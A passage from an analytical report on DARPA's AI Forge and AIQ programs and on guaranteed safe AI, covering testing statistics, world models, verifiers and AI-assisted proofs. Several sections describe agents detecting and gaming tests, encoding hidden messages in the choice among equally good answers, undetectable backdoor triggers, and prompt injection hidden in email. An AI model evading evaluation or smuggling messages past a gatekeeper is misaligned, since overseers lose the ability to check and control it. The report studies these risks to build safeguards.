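| ANSR | Drone that combines networks with rules | Mostly purpose-built networks, with some language models as parts | Whole flights | Full | Yes, including a red team |
| FACT | Chatbot that makes its user stop and think | Llama 3 8B (2024) in the main experiment | One remark at a time | Full, for training | Only in studies of a board game |
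| EMHAT | Simulated human teammates | Existing language models | Whole simulated missions | Not needed | None stated |
| FoundSci | Autonomous scientist | None published | Long research projects, as planned | Not stated | None stated |
| AIQ | Generative models | Llama and five others, chosen in 2024 | Mostly single answers | None, as a goal | Marginal |

ANSR is the only effort that combines long sequences of actions, full access to the system and an opponent. The stakes are also high, because the drone's payload is meant to shorten the time between detecting something and acting on it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. But ANSR's teams have full access because they build the systems themselves, and an outside team rarely has that kind of access to a company's best model.

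EMHAT and FoundSci cover generative models and agents less than the table suggests. EMHAT uses language models to simulate people in its missions, and its aim is to study teams, not to show that an agent is dependable. FoundSci has no known results.

Because AIQ concentrates on single answers, a theory that meets its 5 percent target could still be far off about how an agent will do on a long task. Suppose a theory predicts that a model will get each step right 99.5 percent of the time, and the true figure is 99 percent. If the task has 200 independent steps and all of them must go right, the theory predicts success 37 percent of the time, but the true rate is 13 percent. Real agents can also notice and undo mistakes, and an early mistake can change every later step. Predicting how a long task will end would therefore require a second theory, about how the steps affect one another.

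AIQ's models have also aged. Apart from Llama, which Meta kept updating, every model on the 2024 list came out between 2020 and 2023. Phi-2 has only 2.7 billion parameters. These models take a question or a picture and return an answer, a label or an image.

The military now uses much more capable models and wants to give them more to do. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its generative AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Ten days earlier, DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) described Project Griffin, in which the Army hopes to build agents that read data from sensors across its networks and respond to attackers automatically. An Army official worried that attackers could target the agents ("if the adversaries attack our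 agents, now we're exposed"), a risk that AIQ's 5 percent target would not measure.

AIQ's theories could still apply to newer models, since many are also transformers. But someone would have to show that they apply to a model with tools, a memory and a long record of its earlier actions in its context.

### Where AI Forge came from

AI Forge is the first of DARPA's assurance efforts to start from frontier models and agents. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's AI standards center. The center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the program began. It is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and NIST's publication of that title describes its work as including voluntary agreements with AI companies and unclassified evaluations of national security risks.

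This program began with the White House, whereas most DARPA programs begin with a program manager's idea. America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a technology program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with the standards center and NSF as partners. In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on the hardest problems. The agenda DARPA published that June does not name the companies.

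DARPA justifies the program much as Turek justified AI Forward, by arguing that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. Marge puts it more bluntly in his slides: "The market will not solve this organically." The argument is plausible for an agent that has to work with secret and unclassified data without mixing them, but less convincing for interpretability, which several leading companies already study.

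The June agenda contains 15 challenges, five under each of the plan's three headings. Interpretability means making a system's behavior understandable to the people responsible for it. AI control means ensuring that systems do what their operators intend as they become more capable and independent. Adversarial robustness means keeping systems working under attack, including attacks by other AI systems that can probe for weaknesses thousands of times a second.

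### Explaining what an agent did

Many interpretability methods find only correlations. For example, they might show that a pattern inside a model tends to appear when the model recommends a northern route. DARPA wants causal claims that people can test. A researcher could suppress the pattern and see whether the model recommends a different route. A correct causal account should also predict what the model will do under untested conditions. AIQ's theorists hope to make such predictions mathematically, without looking inside the model.

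It isn't clear that AI Forge's researchers will be able to look inside the models either. According to *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, the first cycle offers cloud access instead of models that universities can host themselves. Applicants have to estimate how many "compute or model credits" they need, and model credits usually buy only a model's outputs. If companies don't give researchers access to their best models' internal values, teams will have to do causal research on open models and hope that the results carry over, as AIQ's teams do.

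Another challenge is to find the cause of failures that appear only after a long series of steps, without access to the system's internals. Suppose an agent that orders supplies misreads a date at step 3 and sends a shipment to the wrong port at step 60. An investigator could correct the date and run the rest of the task again. One rerun would prove little, because the agent might take a different path by chance. But if it failed in 45 of 50 reruns with the wrong date and in 5 of 50 with the right one, the misread date would be the likely cause.

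This takes many more reruns when early events matter only in combination. With 20 suspicious events there are 190 pairs to check, and at 50 reruns per pair an investigator would need 9,500 reruns. DARPA writes that today's black-box methods cover only short sequences, and it wants methods that still work on systems in use, where the surroundings may have changed since the failure.

A related challenge covers how the agent forms goals, makes plans, chooses tools and updates its memory. DARPA suggests looking for behavioral "fingerprints" of common kinds of failure, so that an investigator who recognizes one has a hypothesis to test. Experts can't do this by hand for every system, so DARPA also wants software that produces explanations automatically. It warns that such software could generate "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much, the same danger that FACT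 was meant to reduce. An automatic explanation therefore needs a check that is more reliable than the explanation itself.

Like FoundSci, the last interpretability challenge concerns AI that does science, but it focuses on how people can verify the work of an AI scientist that knows more than they do. Some results are easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify, but others depend on judgment or on experiments that take years. DARPA proposes combining expert opinion with AI judges and testing whether the judges are reliable. A simple test would be to plant errors in finished research and count how many the judges find, although this would measure only their skill at finding errors that people know how to plant.

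### Predicting how an agent will perform

Of the 15 challenges, predictive evaluation is the most like AIQ. DARPA lists it under AI control and, much like Shafto, complains that results on today's benchmarks don't predict how a system will perform in use. Its two reasons are that benchmarks leave out the complexity of real operations and that capable agents may learn that they are in a test and "game" it. The standards center also takes the second problem seriously, and NIST features its research on agents that cheat in evaluations.

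AIQ's theories and the data kernel method would also fail for an agent that behaves differently in tests, even if evaluators asked it more questions, because both start from its answers.

As a remedy, DARPA proposes that evaluators change an agent's surroundings while it works, instead of giving it a fixed list of tasks and counting successes. For example, while an agent plans a convoy's route, they might close a bridge or give it two contradictory reports about the same road. They would learn how the agent fails as well as how often. They would also have to keep changing the tests so that newer agents couldn't learn them from training data.

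AIQ's target concerns average accuracy, but DARPA also wants estimates of rare, catastrophic failures. Their rates are hard to estimate by testing alone. As with the drone's perception, showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. At two hours per test mission, that would be almost seven years of running time, though evaluators could run many at once.

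A common shortcut is to test the dangerous situations directly. Suppose an agent meets contradictory orders in one mission in 1,000 and then makes a disastrous choice 10 percent of the time. The overall rate is

0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001,

or one mission in 10,000. A few hundred tests with contradictory orders would give a reasonable estimate of the 10 percent. But evaluators still have to know how often such orders occur in real missions, and the calculation leaves out every dangerous situation they didn't think of. DARPA's answer to the second problem is structured red-teaming, in which people actively look for failures such as deception or a gradual change in the agent's goals.

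For the measurement challenge under its adversarial robustness heading, DARPA wants common tests of how well systems withstand attack, with results credible enough for officials who certify systems. It borrows its standards from cybersecurity, where a good test should be repeatable and state what it assumes the attacker can do. Neither this challenge nor predictive evaluation has a numerical target like AIQ's 5 percent, so a team could improve on current tests and claim success even if no one had decided how accurate its predictions needed to be.

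### Money, governance and results so far

AI Forge funds "Project Ventures", short research projects led by universities. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million each. With so few awards a year, many of the 15 challenges may get no project.

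Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles applications and contracts. Each university can submit one proposal of up to five pages on one challenge. A Governing Council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-leader, picks some teams to present at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Teams are supposed to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so outsiders should be able to check and reuse the results.

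According to Marge, AI companies and national security agencies each have an advisory board. The companies' contributions include computing power and credits for their models. On its program page, DARPA offers them in return the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, which gives them a say in how their own products will be judged. AI Forge has no rule for the companies as clear as AIQ's separation of theorists and testers, though universities do the research and the council makes the awards. DARPA may have to rely on the companies, since only they can provide access to their models.

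DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. By August 2026 the first cycle had closed, according to the company GovSignals, which still counted no active Project Ventures. No award appears to have become public since. DARPA may have chosen teams without announcing them, but even if it has, results are unlikely before the second half of 2027 because the projects last 12 months.

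DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months because AI research moves quickly, whereas AIQ's phases last 18 months. The second version, summarized in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, replaces the 15 challenges with nine and adds a fourth heading, AI assurance. The two challenges under that heading are to verify scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise, which continues the earlier challenge on AI scientists, and to "maintain defensible mission assurance over time." The interpretability heading now includes predicting failures as they emerge.

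In late November, the timetable on GovSignals' page still gave October 23 as a future date for the next schedule. Frequent revision keeps the agenda current, but DARPA will probably revise the challenges at least twice before the first projects finish.

### From guaranteed performance to an assurance case

DARPA's language shifted from guarantees to empirical evidence between AIQ and AI Forge. When DARPA announced AIQ in 2024, it wanted mathematics that would provide the "guarantees necessary to deploy the technology safely and effectively". Kitware was still writing about "guaranteed performance" in December 2025. Six months later, DARPA asked AI Forge's teams for "rigorous, empirical evidence" that could support an assurance case.

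DARPA seems to be retreating from guarantees. In the June agenda, it concedes that guaranteeing the integrity of training data is "likely intractable" for models trained on text from across the internet, and asks how to limit the damage instead. In one of the control challenges, it first asks how to guarantee a property but then asks for "the strongest possible evidence" of it. None of the 15 challenges calls for a mathematical theory of what a model can do.

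But DARPA has continued to pursue guarantees alongside evidence. ANSR came two years before AIQ, and DARPA described its aim as "evidence-based techniques that support confident assurance judgments". That aim also suits the officials who approve military systems. Staff of the Defense Department's chief AI office, with colleagues from MITRE and the laboratory that evaluates ANSR, published their own assurance framework in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025). DARPA also still pays for proofs. It opened CLARA, which requires software to prove its answers, less than four months before it published the AI Forge agenda. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that the need for high assurance is itself slowing the military's adoption of AI.

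The programs also test different hypotheses. AIQ's is that mathematics can guarantee a model's capabilities, and AI Forge's is that research shared among competing companies can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often the model will be right, what the agent can do with its tools, who might attack it, and what happens when it fails. AIQ could have succeeded completely and still provided only part of this information.

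So AI Forge is mainly a different task, but DARPA does seem to have lowered its expectations on one point. In AIQ it hoped for guarantees about a model's own behavior, whereas in AI Forge it uses words like "provably" mostly for the software around the models, such as protocols that let agents cooperate when an enemy has taken over some of them. Such protocols are closer to the programs engineers already know how to verify. For the models themselves, DARPA asks mostly for tests, explanations and evidence, although it suggests that researchers might be able to bound the influence of corrupted training data.

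DARPA has not explained how the two programs relate to each other. The June agenda doesn't mention AIQ, although a theory that predicted a model's accuracy would be useful evidence in an assurance case. The agenda also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, or what officials should do when a proof and a test support different conclusions.

These questions get harder over time. Suppose officials approve an agent in March on the basis of thousands of tests, and the company updates the model in May. Repeating every test after every update would be slow and expensive, but relying on the old results would assume that nothing important had changed. The second agenda lists this problem as a research challenge, so for now officials have to decide when old evidence is no longer valid.

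## Whether mathematical guarantees can hold for open-ended frontier systems

A proof that remained valid after an update would spare officials from repeating thousands of tests. Some researchers go further and argue that tests alone can never be enough for the most capable AI systems. These frontier systems are increasingly open-ended, meaning nobody can list their tasks, inputs and surroundings in advance. Critics doubt that anyone can prove much about such systems.

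### Capability, safety and aims

The dispute is partly about what a guarantee would cover. A capability guarantee concerns how well a system performs, for example that a model will answer at least 90 percent of a hospital's dosage questions correctly. A safety guarantee rules out or limits a particular harm, for example by ensuring that a drug pump never exceeds a set dose, whatever the model recommends. A guarantee about aims would concern what the system is trying to achieve, for example that it recommends a drug to help the patient and not to please the doctor.

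Guarantees about a system's competence, its aims and the limits on its actions are separate, and none implies another. A model that is provably excellent at chemistry may be dangerous because of that skill. A dose limit on an infusion pump prevents overdoses even if the model controlling the pump is incompetent, and a system with good aims can still make a fatal mistake.

Neither AIQ nor ANSR seeks guarantees about an AI system's aims. AIQ seeks guarantees about capability, while ANSR mainly seeks guarantees about safety, such as that a drone will stay out of a keep-out zone. DARPA also wanted assurance that the drone would complete its mission, which is a matter of capability.

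### Why testing may not be enough

Rare failures take a great many tests to rule out. By the rule that n independent tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, showing a rate below one in a million takes

n ≈ 3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000 tests.

If each test takes an hour, the tests would take about 340 years, or four months with 1,000 copies running at once. A single failure would raise the number of tests required to about 4.7 million.

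In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The test supports that conclusion only weakly, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of a clean run. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

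Small failure rates also add up over a long task. An agent that is 99.9 percent reliable at each of 1,000 independent steps finishes without an error with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the system notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the figure rises to about 90 percent. To reach 99 percent without repairs, it could fail at no more than one step in 100,000, and evaluators would need to observe about 300,000 steps without an error to show that.

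Dalrymple and colleagues add that testers can miss failures that other people find easily. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Like Turek, Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory but a weaker one for proof, because the models that structural engineers use give estimates and not guarantees, as Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

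### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

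Suppose an AI system schedules power stations. The world model would cover demand, the weather and the flow of electricity through the grid. The specification might be that the chance of overloading any line in the next hour stays below one in a million. The system proposes a schedule, and the verifier passes it on only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Otherwise simpler software runs the grid. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI system, because the verifier checks only its output.

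The components vary in rigor. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a model derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a method that can calculate, when it stops, how much of the system's possible behavior it has not covered.

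The approach would have political advantages too. Regulators and the public could read the assumptions and dispute them. Rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs.

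### ARIA's change of course

The main attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a program Dalrymple started at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" like the verifier in the grid example.

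ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The program had been about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper, but he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann wrote that ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for modeling and proof. Another reason for the change, she wrote, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

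ARIA also canceled a planned round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, the projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. The projects made sense only if developers might keep high-risk models off the open market, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false.

These reasons concern timing and politics, and they don't show that the mathematics failed. But because of the change, the program will probably end without testing its boldest claim, that a very capable general-purpose system can do useful work in the physical world behind a verified gatekeeper.

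The program now has £59 million and concentrates on software security. Ammann directs it, and Dalrymple is an adviser. ARIA's chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office behind AI Forward. Eight new projects, with £22 million between them, will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

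Under ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The first projects were due to start on September 1, 2026, and the program is to end in late 2027.

### Specifying open-ended tasks

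Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications for general-purpose systems are hard to write. They consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. The requirement could instead be that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

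A system can satisfy a measurable substitute without preventing the harm it stands for. If engineers define harmful advice as advice that leads to complaints, for example, a system optimized to avoid complaints might learn to give bad advice that people don't notice. Dickson raises a similar difficulty with misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

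The best reply, from Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that engineers need to specify only the states that a particular system must avoid, not everything people want. A specification for a whole system may also be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, an engineer can require that a self-driving car never hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

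This works for a car or a power grid because engineers know roughly what can go wrong. Ammann concedes that it does not work for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She hopes to recover some generality by using the same tools to produce many narrow applications. A commenter on her article asked what share of economically valuable work such applications could cover. That share matters because a company that buys an AI assistant usually wants it to handle requests that nobody foresaw, and nobody has written specifications for those requests.

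### Modeling the world

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not cause a failure in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50 to 40 percent.

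Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

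Ammann answers that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model may correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make any sequence that might. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is not yet possible. Dalrymple and colleagues give the more modest example of a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That would require a list of pathogens rather than a simulated body.

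Cautious models can rule out useful behavior, most obviously when they include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. But if a self-driving car's model allows pedestrians to do anything, including jump in front of it, the car can be proved safe only if it stays parked. If the model assumes that pedestrians stay on the sidewalk, engineers can prove something about a moving car, but the proof does not apply when a child runs into the road. It isn't clear that there is a useful model between these extremes for an agent that deals with people all day.

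Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a guarantee based on a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They are right, and explicit assumptions help critics find the false ones, but one false assumption, stated or not, can invalidate the whole guarantee.

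Their own formula shows how quickly errors in the model matter. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 1,000 and n at 1,000, this comes to 37 percent, the same as for the agent with 1,000 steps, so even a flawless proof could give only a very weak guarantee.

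### Changing conditions

Most statistical guarantees assume that the future will resemble the test. Dobriban notes that a developer does not know the true distribution of prompts, because it depends on what future users will do. Conformal prediction needs past cases that represent those users, and smoothness bounds help only with questions close to known ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If human drivers get used to the cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, a million safe miles from before the change are no longer good evidence. Powerful AI will itself create new situations, so they recommend assuming that conditions will shift.

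With a world model, a proof covers every situation the model allows, however rare it was in past data. Engineers can also monitor whether reality still fits the model. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This is one of his weaker points, because the guarantee holds only if the model fits reality, and the monitor checks whether it does.

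Ammann describes a design that makes safety easier to prove. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system while a simple, trusted controller stands by. At each moment, the verifier has to show only that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety if it took over a step or two later. For example, an AI pilot could make any maneuver that left the drone with enough battery to reach a landing site.

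This is probably the best way to handle changing conditions, and it is close to what DARPA's Assured Autonomy program did. But it requires a safe state to return to. A drone can land, but an agent that has published a secret or transferred money to a thief may be unable to undo it. For such an agent, the verifier would have to approve each irreversible action in advance, which again requires specifying which actions are acceptable.

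### Opponents

A low average failure rate offers little protection against someone who is looking for failures. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, an attacker who tries a million random prompts a day has a 63 percent chance of finding a failure on the first day. Real attackers don't search at random, so they may need far fewer attempts.

AI is making such searches easier. According to ARIA's call for proposals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These flaws were in ordinary software, but they show how much a determined search can find after years of testing.

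Proof has its clearest advantage against attackers because it covers every input, so they gain nothing by trying more of them. DARPA's HACMS program, which Fisher led, applied formal methods to the control software of real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. The software withstood intense attacks.

The HACMS result was for conventional software with a definite specification, and it does not cover attacks that bypass the software. ARIA excludes phishing, misconfiguration, tampering by suppliers and physical attacks from its claims, and estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30 to 40 percent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

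The boundary is harder to draw for a language model. An attacker can hide an instruction in an ordinary email, and no one has a formal definition that separates such instructions from legitimate ones. Engineers can instead verify the software around the model. For example, they might prove that an agent cannot send files outside the company, even if an email causes it to try. An attacker could still influence actions the agent is permitted to take, such as choosing which supplier to pay.

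### Models that recognize a test

All the testing calculations assume that a system behaves in use as it did in the tests. DARPA's AI Forge agenda warns that capable agents may be able to tell when they are being tested. If a system can do this, three million successful tests show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons testing can't provide strong guarantees.

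A proof about the network itself would not have this weakness, since it would cover the model's behavior both in tests and in use. But Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools. Simplifying the arithmetic doesn't help much, because computers round numbers and a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the real model. Ammann largely agrees, and writes that guaranteed safe AI does not try to prove things about large models.

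The gatekeeper checks each proposed action while the system is in use, so it doesn't need to predict how the system will behave. If the power schedule comes with a valid proof, the grid is safe to the extent that the world model is accurate, whatever the system's goal was.

Even a correct answer could carry a hidden message, though. If 1,024 schedules are equally good, the choice among them can convey ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. Engineers could ask for the cheapest schedule and add a fixed rule for breaking ties. The system could then return only that answer or none. This suits scheduling, but a request for a legal argument or a battle plan has no unique answer.

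None of this guarantees anything about a system's aims. Ammann states that the approach contains a system and does not try to change its goals. For open-ended work, where the gatekeeper lacks a good specification, people would still have to rely on evidence about what the system is trying to do.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the labor required was enough to keep most engineers from using formal proof. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the proofs ran to about 165,000 lines, and that re-verifying the system after adding one feature took about another person-year. Evidence from seL4 and similar projects suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement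 being proved.

AI has reduced this effort very quickly. In April 2026, *PROMISE* (2026) still described AI methods as far from scaling to large verification projects. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported that an AI agent had proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single hard lemma can take an expert days to prove.

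Kan and colleagues removed the human proofs and gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time. A program checked each attempt and returned the exact step that had failed, and the agent could retry up to 30 times. It succeeded on the first attempt for 79 percent of the lemmas. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. If a human expert needed an hour per lemma, the same work would take about two years full-time.

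The agent may have seen the original proofs in training, but Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the human ones, apart from trivial cases. It also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no previous Lean proof, although some had counterparts in the original version of Iris.

A more important limit is that people had already done much of the work by writing the definitions, dividing the theory into lemmas and showing that each lemma was provable. An agent that verifies a new program has to find provable lemmas itself. Other results are less complete. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites a 94 percent success rate for the leading agent on another collection of verification problems. In November, *ProofCoder* (2026) reported an improvement from 47 to 60 percent on its own benchmarks, at about half the previous cost.

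As in the ScenicProver work, nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a separate program checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this program can be a few hundred lines of code. People do have to prevent the AI from changing the problem it was given. Kan and colleagues' software rejected any attempt that added an axiom, left a proof unfinished or altered the lemma.

Someone also has to check that the theorem being proved is the right one. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) explains that writing a formal statement and a model of the program still takes expertise in programming, specification and proof. By Donaldson's account, the verified compiler CompCert has about 42,000 lines, of which 32,000 are proof and 4,000 define what programs in each language mean. If AI wrote the whole proof, people would still have to read those definitions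 carefully, because a mistake there could make the theorem irrelevant.

AI can also help with specifications, for instance by finding cases where two versions conflict, but a person has to decide which version is right. Ammann accepts in the thesis that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's program aims to help people check them.

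Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most where a short specification covers a large amount of work. It helps much less with the obstacles that open-ended systems face. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving but not, in the near term, with modeling the physical world. The results of 2026 show that AI helps with proving much more than he suggested, but they don't yet contradict his prediction about modeling.

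### Guarantees that can survive

Code is the most promising case. Donaldson's project Keystone, which ARIA funds, will use AI and proof checkers to build verified software for running language models. A proof might show, for example, that one user's conversation can never reach another user, but it would not limit what the model writes. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI translate old programs into safer languages, with a proof that the new program does the same thing. The old program supplies much of the specification, though it may contain faults that the new one should not copy.

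The same method works for mathematics. People can rely on a theorem produced by a completely unpredictable frontier model, because the checker certifies the theorem and not the model.

Mathematical guarantees are also well suited to bounded components. In the interview about ARIA's change of plan, Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. His paper with colleagues lists machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places. These would be useful even if no one ever verified a general-purpose model. However, as with ANSR's drone, a proof about one component does not remove the risk from the others.

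A buyer also has to know that the component is the one the proof covers. Dickson observes that a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model it runs on. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular piece of software, but someone still has to check that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Donaldson notes that for software with unlimited memory, most interesting verification problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program would ever delete a certain file. Someone could then take any program that never touches the file and add an instruction at the end to delete it. The new program would delete the file only if the original program finishes, so using the tool on the new program would show whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine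 this. Real computers have limited memory, but the number of possible states grows so fast that checking them all is usually infeasible.

Other negative results concern inferring what people want and testing models. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that most kinds of data about a person's choices don't reveal exactly what the person wants, even in unlimited amounts. For example, a driver who always takes the shortest road may want to save time or fuel. They also note that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to find without already knowing what it is. Good test results therefore don't prove that a model has no such trigger.

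These results rule out a general method, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. Engineers can write software in a form that is easy to verify, and they can reject any program the verifier can't handle. They could do the same with an agent by letting it act only through short plans in a simple language without open-ended loops. The agent could do less, but the verifier could check every plan before the agent carried it out.
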